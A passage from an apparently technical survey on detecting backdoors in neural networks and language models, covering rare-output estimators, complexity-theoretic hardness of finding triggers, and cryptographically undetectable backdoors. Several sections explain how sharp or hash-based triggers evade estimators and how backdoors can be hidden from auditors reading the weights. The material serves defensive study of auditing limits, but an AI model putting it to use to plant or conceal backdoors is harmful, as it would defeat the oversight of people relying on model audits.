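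Two of the estimators use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the bad output more common, then corrects for the change. Suppose the output needs two particular input tokens, each with a probability of 1/1,000, so its true probability is one in a million. If the new distribution gives each token a probability of 1/2, a quarter of the samples succeed. Each success is weighted by (0.001/0.5)<sup>2</sup>, or 4 in a million, so the average is again one in a million. Both estimators first use gradients to find which tokens to favour, and one is an adaptation of GCG.

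Another estimator, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), can estimate the probability of a bad output without finding an input that causes it. It splits the model's final internal values into two parts and treats them as independent. Suppose 10 of 1,000 sampled inputs have a high first part, 10 others have a high second part, and the bad output occurs only when both are high. None of the sampled inputs produces the bad output, but pairing every first part with every second part gives a million combinations, 100 of which do, so the estimate is 1 in 10,000.

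Wu and Hilton give an extreme example of why this could be useful. Nobody can find an input that a good hash function turns into a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random. In their experiments, though, importance sampling was more accurate than QLD.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) retested these methods on the same models and added a new one, GA-AMLS. GA-AMLS fits a smooth distribution to the final internal values and draws a population of points from it. It discards the points on which the target token is furthest from having the highest score, replaces them with altered copies of the rest, and repeats this until the token scores highest. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions of points kept in each round. If half are kept each time, 20 rounds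 give an estimate of about one in a million.

Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. The earlier study had adjusted such estimates using the true probabilities, which an auditor would not have. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, GA-AMLS was the most accurate method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. QLD did better than GA-AMLS when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, because its estimates tend to be too high. Parulekar and Liu stress that GA-AMLS estimates risk and does not certify safety, since the points it finds may not correspond to any text.

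None of these studies planted a trigger, but a sharp trigger, meaning one where near misses have no effect, would defeat the estimators. Importance sampling has to find inputs that contain the trigger, and gradients would not guide it to them. QLD and GA-AMLS use only the activations from sampled inputs and the final step that turns activations into token scores. If the backdoor changes neither, both methods give the same estimate as for a clean model. A less sharp backdoor might alter the activations on ordinary inputs in ways these two methods could detect.

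Wu and Hilton suggest looking for hidden behaviour with a distribution that gives every possible input some probability. The definition of "bad" would have to be so strict that no model could meet it by accident. But in uniformly random text, a particular four-token phrase from the vocabulary of Khilar's model has a probability of only about 2 × 10<sup>−19</sup> at any given position. The rarest outputs in the tests had a probability of 10<sup>−9</sup>, and the typical spread of the errors was already between 0.6 and 3.1 powers of ten. An estimate below one in a billion could therefore be correct for a model that contains the trigger. A narrower distribution would make the trigger more likely to appear, but the auditor would have to guess what kind of text the trigger is.

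## How hard the search problem is in theory

Every method described so far fails on some models, because it runs out of time or its bounds are too loose. Better tools may remove some of these failures, but others come from the problem itself. Complexity theorists study how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input, whatever the method.

Complexity theorists sort problems into classes. P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore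 give one for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP. Nobody knows whether P equals NP. Lance Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), calls this the biggest open problem in mathematics and doesn't expect AI to settle it soon.

### Finding one bad input

For a ReLU network, the input question (does any permitted input cause a bad output?) is NP-complete. Wurm credits this result to Katz and colleagues and to Sälzer and Lange (2021), who proved it even for very simple networks. The question is in NP because an auditor can confirm that an input is bad just by running the network on it.

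The other half of the proof converts 3-SAT puzzles into networks, much as the sat_relu benchmark does. Solving a 3-SAT puzzle means finding true-or-false values that satisfy every clause in a list, where each clause contains at most three variables or their negations. For $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, Wurm builds a network with $n$ inputs and $4n+2m+1$ further units that outputs the number of satisfied clauses. Fractional inputs never score higher than the zeros and ones they round to, so the output reaches $m$ for some input exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for finding bad inputs would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

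The opposite question, whether a region is safe, belongs to co-NP, the class in which every "no" answer has evidence that is quick to check, in this case a counterexample. Most theorists believe that NP and co-NP differ. If they do, some safe networks have no short proof of safety in any format, so the checkable proofs that the VNN-COMP organisers want from every verifier will sometimes be extremely long.

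These results assume exact arithmetic. Wurm, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) instead studied networks that compute with a fixed number of bits. They found that when the definition of "bad" can refer to individual bits, verification is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE contains both NP and co-NP and is probably larger than either.

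### Finding a trigger

The trigger question is whether one patch exists that works for all images. Questions of the form "is there an A such that every B passes a quick check?", with A and B both reasonably short, make up the class Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>. This class is on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The first level contains NP, which uses only "exists", and co-NP, which uses only "for all". Each higher level adds another alternation between "exists" and "for all".

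Wurm proves that the trigger question for ReLU networks is Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>-complete when the trigger is a patch in a fixed place whose pixels take values from a finite list. The proof starts from a known Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>-complete problem, which is to decide whether the first group of variables in a formula can be set so that no setting of the second group satisfies it. Wurm builds the clause-counting network for this formula, with the first group as the pixels under the patch and the second group as the rest of the image. The network outputs the attacker's class whenever the count is below $m-\tfrac12$, so a patch forces this class on every image exactly when its pixel values leave the formula without a solution.

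Suppose the two clauses are "*u* or *v*" and "*u* or not *v*", where *u* is the patch pixel and *v* is the only other pixel. The network outputs the attacker's class if the number of true clauses is below 1.5. If the patch is black (*u* = 0), exactly one clause is true whatever *v* is, so the network always outputs the attacker's class and the black pixel is a trigger. If the patch is white (*u* = 1), both clauses are always true, so the network always outputs the other class. With 100 patch pixels there would be 2<sup>100</sup> possible patches, and checking even one of them is co-NP-complete.

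#### Why robustness checks are not enough

A complete verifier can answer one "for all" question at a time, such as whether a given patch works on every image. An auditor might hope to determine whether a trigger exists by running a modest number of these checks, choosing each one based on earlier answers.

Wurm's theorem means that no complete scheme can replace the search over patches with polynomially many robustness checks, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. If polynomially many checks were always enough, the trigger question would be in Δ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>, the class of problems that can be solved in polynomial time given instant answers to NP questions. Since the trigger question is Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>-complete, every other problem in Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup> would be in this class too, and all the higher levels of the hierarchy would collapse into it. Most theorists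 expect the levels to be different, though nobody has proved it.

The theorem matters less for small patches because its extra level of difficulty appears only when the patch can grow with the network. Nine pixels that are each black or white can form only 512 patches, so a search can check them all. With 256 grey levels there are 4.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> patches, too many to check in practice. Complexity theorists would still treat this number as a constant because it does not grow with the network.

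Checking a finite set of images, as Pham and Sun did, also removes the extra level and puts the question back in NP. Wurm leaves open how hard it is to decide whether a trigger works on a given share of all possible inputs.

#### Questions about influence and weights

An auditor could instead ask whether the pixels under the patch affect the output at all. Wurm shows that this question is co-NP-complete, one level below the trigger question in the polynomial hierarchy. The auditor can answer it with an existing tool for comparing networks, using two copies of the network whose inputs match outside the patch. But almost any trained network would fail this test, because every pixel usually has some small effect.

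Allowing a small effect keeps the question in co-NP, since it still has only one "for all". But a network without a hidden trigger can also fail this test, because a conspicuous patch on an image or an added word in a prompt sometimes should change the answer. A trigger is suspicious because it produces the same answer on every image, and testing for that requires both "exists" and "for all".

Analyzing changes to the weights is harder still. Wurm considers whether small errors in the stored weights, such as those an attacker might cause by flipping bits in memory, can produce a bad output. This problem is complete for ∃ℝ, the class of problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. ∃ℝ contains NP and is probably larger.

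The result holds even for networks without ReLUs, in which each unit passes on its weighted sum unchanged. The input question for such networks is in P if the weights are known. If they are unknown, the network multiplies unknowns by unknowns, and mixed-integer linear programming cannot describe it compactly unless ∃ℝ equals NP. Attention also multiplies unknowns, but this theorem does not cover it.

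### Triggers that exist only between the permitted values

Wurm's proof depends on the finite list of pixel values. If the patch can also take values between those on the list, the search can find "triggers" that no permitted patch matches.

The example uses a single variable *u* and the clause "*u* or not *u* or *u*", which is always true. The clause-counting network has one pixel $z$, and it represents the two literals as

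$$\alpha_u=2\,(z-\tfrac12)\quad\text{and}\quad \alpha_{\neg u}=2\,(\tfrac12-z),$$

each cut off below 0 and above 1. The count is $\alpha_u+\alpha_{\neg u}+\alpha_u$, cut off at 1, and the attacker's class wins if it is below ½. A black pixel ($z=0$) gives $\alpha_{\neg u}=1$ and a white pixel ($z=1$) gives $\alpha_u=1$, so the count is 1 in both cases and neither is a trigger. At $z=\tfrac12$, both literals are 0, as if *u* were neither true nor false. The count is then 0 and the attacker's class wins. In fact, any value between 0.25 and 0.625 works, although the only permitted values are 0 and 1.

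The spike network from earlier sections has a similar gap. Its bad inputs lie between 0.6365 and 0.6375. An 8-bit image stores brightness in steps of 1/255, and the two nearest levels are 0.6353 and 0.6392. A solver that treats the pixel as continuous will correctly report a trigger for the mathematical network, but no 8-bit image can contain it.

Wurm suggests that this may be why gradient methods reconstruct triggers that nobody planted. It could explain why some candidates stop working once the search rounds them to real pixels or tokens, a known weakness of methods like PEZ. It does not explain the substitute triggers that GCG found in the 2023 challenge, because GCG tests its candidates as real tokens and those strings did control the models.

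The example shows that the proof of hardness fails for continuous triggers, but it does not show that the continuous problem is easier. Wurm shows that this problem is in Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup> and leaves open whether it is complete for that class. A proof that no trigger exists can use the continuous relaxation, because if no continuous patch works, no permitted patch works either.

### Transformers

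The results so far concern ReLU networks with a fixed number of inputs. A transformer can read texts of different lengths, which makes the search a different problem.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study whether any text makes a given transformer output 1 at its last position. They prove that this problem is undecidable for a class of idealised transformers, which means that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every transformer in the class. These transformers compute with exact numbers and accept texts of any length. Their attention selects the position with the highest score, or averages over tied positions. They also receive each position's number and the sum of all position numbers up to that point. The proof translates an undecidable tiling puzzle into such transformers. The problem remains undecidable even if the number of bits in each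 value grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

Limiting the length of the text makes the problem decidable for any transformer that a computer can run, because an algorithm can try every text within the limit. The problem's complexity then depends on how the limit is written. If it is written in unary, with one mark per token, the problem is NP-complete. If it is written in binary, the problem is complete for NEXPTIME, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have evidence that an algorithm can check in exponential time.

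The difference arises because theorists measure difficulty against the length of the question. A million takes only 20 binary digits to write, so a text of a million tokens is far longer than the question. An auditor has to run the model on a million tokens either way, so the NP-complete version describes the task better. The NEXPTIME version does support a firmer conclusion, because theorists have proved that NEXPTIME-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm.

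Real models store every number with a fixed number of bits, which also makes the problem decidable, even for texts of unlimited length. Sälzer and colleagues show that the problem is in NEXPTIME if the model's position codes repeat after a while. With arbitrary position codes, it is NEXPTIME-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NEXPTIME.

#### Triggers too long to read

*Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies transformers whose attention picks exactly one position. If several positions tie for the highest score, it takes the leftmost or the rightmost. The paper shows that deciding whether such a model accepts any text at all is EXPSPACE-complete. This means the problem is among the hardest that an algorithm can solve with memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, and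 under standard assumptions it takes doubly exponential time.

The reason is that a small transformer can check a very long text. In one example, the model accepts only texts made up of blocks numbered in binary from 0000 to 1111, in order. Each block contains its number, a letter and a separator, and each letter must be one that is allowed to follow the letter in the previous block. These texts have 16 blocks of six symbols, or 96 symbols. With 30-digit binary numbers, the same scheme gives texts of about 34 billion symbols, but the model only needs to be modestly larger.

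Bergsträßer and colleagues then use such texts to record the steps of a computation. For some constant $c>0$, there are models of size about $N$ whose shortest accepted text has length at least $2^{2^{cN}}$. A trigger that long would be impossible to write down.

#### Which assumptions match real models

| Model and texts | Result | Match with real language models |
|---|---|---|
| Exact numbers, highest-score attention, any length | Undecidable | Poor: real models have finite precision and a length limit |
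| Precision grows with the logarithm of length, any length | Undecidable | Poor: real precision is fixed |
| Length limit spelled out token by token | NP-complete | Good on length, but the proof uses idealised attention |
| Length limit given as a binary number | NEXPTIME-complete | Weak: the limit can be far longer than any text a model can read |
| Fixed precision, repeating position codes, any length | In NEXPTIME | Good on arithmetic, not on length |
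| Fixed precision, arbitrary position codes, any length | NEXPTIME-hard | Good on arithmetic, not on length |
| Attention to one position, any length | EXPSPACE-complete | Partial: the result carries over to fixed precision, but not to limited length |

Bergsträßer and colleagues say that their results carry over to fixed-precision arithmetic as long as the computer always performs the operations in the same order. Real hardware does not guarantee a fixed order, as Szász and colleagues showed by building backdoors that depend on the order of addition.

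A language model has a maximum text length, so it cannot process the astronomically long triggers in these proofs. The search problem is still NP-hard under this limit. Ordinary softmax attention can give every position equal weight and so collect a true-or-false value from each one, and the small ReLU network after it can then count satisfied clauses as Wurm's network does.

All these theorems describe families of models that can grow without limit. A single model with a maximum input length has a finite number of inputs, so trying them all would settle the question. GPT-2 accepts up to 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows about 10<sup>4814</sup> full-length inputs, too many to try. Complexity theory leaves open whether a more efficient method could handle that one model.

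The theorems also apply only to methods that always give a correct yes or no. Sälzer and colleagues point out that existing verifiers for transformers are incomplete, so the limits don't apply to them directly. A verifier that sometimes answers "unknown" can be both sound and fast.

### Worst cases and ordinary cases

NP-completeness means that some networks are hard to analyse (unless P equals NP), but most might still be easy. MIT's lecture notes *SAT Algorithms* (2020) report that solvers often handle SAT, an NP-complete logic problem, very efficiently in practice, although some practical problems still take exponential time. The best verifiers likewise solved most of the VNN-COMP 2026 questions. *Galactus the Devourer* (Recht, 2026) calls complexity theory a prime example of a field that solves the puzzles in its own models and forgets the original problem.

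There is also evidence that hard cases are not just rare networks with precisely chosen weights. Wurm describes a result by Soltanalian (2026) about ReLU networks with a little random noise added to every weight. Soltanalian proves that no sound and complete verifier for these networks runs in polynomial time on average over the noise unless NP is contained in BPP. BPP is the class of problems that a randomized algorithm can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error, and most theorists doubt that it contains NP.

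Even typical puzzles are hard to prove unsolvable by resolution, the method most SAT solvers use. Resolution combines pairs of clauses into new ones until it reaches a contradiction. Chvátal and Szemerédi showed that for random 3-SAT formulas whose number of clauses is a large enough multiple of the number of variables, a resolution proof almost always has exponential length. This result applies only to resolution, but it doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. It also matches the results on the sat_relu puzzles, where finding solutions was much easier than proving that none existed.

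The stronger objection to relying on typical cases is that an attacker chooses the model. A network can compute any logical circuit, so an attacker could in principle build in a check that compares a hash of the input with a stored value. Finding the trigger would then be as hard as reversing the hash. Nine tokens chosen at random from the vocabulary of Khilar's model have more than 2<sup>128</sup> possible combinations, too many to try. An auditor might still notice an odd structure in the weights, so an attacker would also want to hide that a backdoor exists.

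### Backdoors designed to be undetectable

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can backdoor a network so that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell it from an honestly trained one much better than by guessing. The attacker can then change the network's answer by changing an input slightly.

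*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) summarises the assumptions under which a backdoor can be made undetectable. If the auditor can only run the model, the only assumption needed is that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and nearly all cryptography depends on them. If the auditor can also read the weights, as gradient searches and solvers do, the 2022 work covers only two kinds of network, each with one hidden layer.

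Wurm's NP-completeness and Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>-completeness results concern the worst case, which may never occur. The cryptographic theorems describe networks that an attacker can produce on purpose, and they rule out efficient detection for nearly all of these networks. But they depend on cryptographic assumptions and cover only the networks they describe.

It is sometimes possible to find bad inputs even when a planted backdoor is undetectable. For one of the two networks from 2022, Bogdanov and colleagues report that anyone can efficiently produce adversarial examples at least as strong as the attacker's without knowing the secret.

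#### Undetectable with unlimited computing

The theorem that Bogdanov and colleagues published in July 2026 is stronger on both counts. It applies to deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the $n$ inputs by a fixed matrix of random numbers from a normal distribution, compressing them into $m$ numbers.
- The remaining layers never stretch or shrink differences by more than a limited factor.
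- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, as pixel values are.

The attacker gets a secret change $z$ that can be added to any input with almost no effect on the output, even though the outputs for an ordinary input $x$ and for $x+z$ should clearly differ. This could help someone get a forbidden image past a filter, for example. The triggers in most earlier sections instead switch the model to a chosen behaviour.

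The theorem guarantees, first, that the honest and backdoored models are statistically almost indistinguishable, even to someone who reads all the weights. The total variation distance between them, which measures how well the best possible test can tell them apart, is about $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to constants and logarithmic factors. Second, without the secret, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a pair whose outputs are nearly as close as those of the attacker's pairs. The attacker's advantage grows roughly as $2^{n/m}$. This guarantee assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, have no polynomial-time solution. New encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers rest on similar assumptions.

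If the first layer compresses the inputs by a factor of 100, the distance is about 0.1. Even a test with unlimited computing power would then correctly classify a single model, equally likely to be honest or backdoored, at most 55% of the time. Lowering that limit to 50.5% would require compression by a factor of 10,000. A CIFAR-10 photograph has only 3,072 values, so compression by 100 leaves about 31 numbers and compression by 10,000 is impossible. The guarantee is therefore strongest for networks with very large inputs and an unusually narrow first layer.

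The two guarantees imply that a perfect solver with unlimited time could find a pair of inputs with nearly equal outputs, because exhaustive search can find the secret. They also imply that finding such a pair would not show that someone had planted it, because networks of this kind without a backdoor contain such pairs too.

#### Language models

In 2024, researchers extended the 2022 results to some language models whose weights the auditor can read. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, this work relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that do the same thing, and the constructions are far from practical. The theorem also compares the backdoored model with an "honest" model that contains a scrambled circuit, which ordinary training does not produce. An auditor who found such a circuit in a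 downloaded language model would have good reason to reject the model.

Bogdanov and colleagues also mention two 2026 constructions for modern image classifiers. One has a proof that efficient algorithms cannot detect it, while the other has only experiments showing that it survives several defences.

If the assumptions of these theorems hold, no efficient method, whether it uses gradients, solvers or something not yet invented, can reliably detect every backdoor that an attacker could plant. But the theorems don't cover backdoors that attackers plant by poisoning ordinary training data. No result in complexity theory shows that these must be hard to find, and Microsoft's scanner found most of the ones in its tests.

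### What the refuted hypothesis changes

Knowing that a problem is NP-complete leaves open how slow the best algorithm must be. It could take $2^n$ steps for $n$ variables, or a number that grows much more slowly but still faster than any polynomial. To get a more specific lower bound, theorists often assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999. Under this hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, for some constant $c>0$.

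The hypothesis is false. OpenAI and Anthropic both published refutations in October 2026, found by their AI models and checked with the proof assistant Lean. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of $n$, and which also counts the solutions. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, for clauses of any fixed length, as

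$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\cdot 2^{\,O\left(n\,\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)},$$

where $O$ hides constant factors. Simpler proofs soon followed, including an 18-page one by Mazor and Pass that Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, describes.

The 3-SAT algorithm in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) is faster than exponential but much slower than polynomial, so it doesn't affect NP-hardness. As Cook explains, 3-SAT still takes more than polynomial time as far as anyone knows. The results that place the trigger question in Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup> and the transformer problems in NEXPTIME or EXPSPACE don't use the hypothesis. The theorems about undetectable backdoors don't use it either. They assume that certain cryptographic problems have no polynomial-time solution, which the new algorithm doesn't contradict.

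More precise lower bounds lose their support. Arguments that a verification problem must take $2^{cn}$ steps because 3-SAT does can no longer rely on that premise. The strong version of the hypothesis, which concerns longer clauses, also fails, so arguments based on it have the same problem. Fortnow notes that the conclusions of these arguments may still be true, but they now need another proof.

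#### Why solvers are no faster yet

The new algorithm does not speed up every problem in NP. Fortnow gives the example of Subset Sum, which asks whether some of $n$ given numbers add up to a target. The best algorithms for it still take about $2^{n/2}$ steps, because translating the problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables for the new algorithm to help.

Networks can contain this problem directly. Suppose $n$ pixels $x_i$ are each 0 or 1, the weights $a_i$ are whole numbers, and the output is

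$$1-\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i a_i x_i-T\Big)-\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(T-\sum_i a_i x_i\Big).$$

The output is 1 exactly when the weights of the white pixels add up to $T$. This network has only two ReLU units, but finding an input that makes it output 1 is the Subset Sum problem. The problem is hard only if the weights have roughly as many binary digits as there are pixels. The difficulty comes from restricting the pixels to 0 and 1, not from the number of activation patterns.

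Ordinary networks would face a similar problem with translation. A solver would have to turn every multiplication and addition into logical clauses about individual bits, which can take hundreds of variables for a single operation. If an algorithm is only slightly faster than exponential in the number of variables, these extra variables can easily add more running time than the algorithm saves.

The gain is also tiny for formulas of any realistic size. If the hidden constant in the exponent were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent would fall to half of $n$ only when $n$ reached 2<sup>256</sup>, or about 10<sup>77</sup> variables. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the details of OpenAI's paper that the fastest version of the actual algorithm tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses. No computer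 could store such a formula. The calculation applies only to OpenAI's algorithm, but nobody seems to have published a practical solver based on any of the later proofs.
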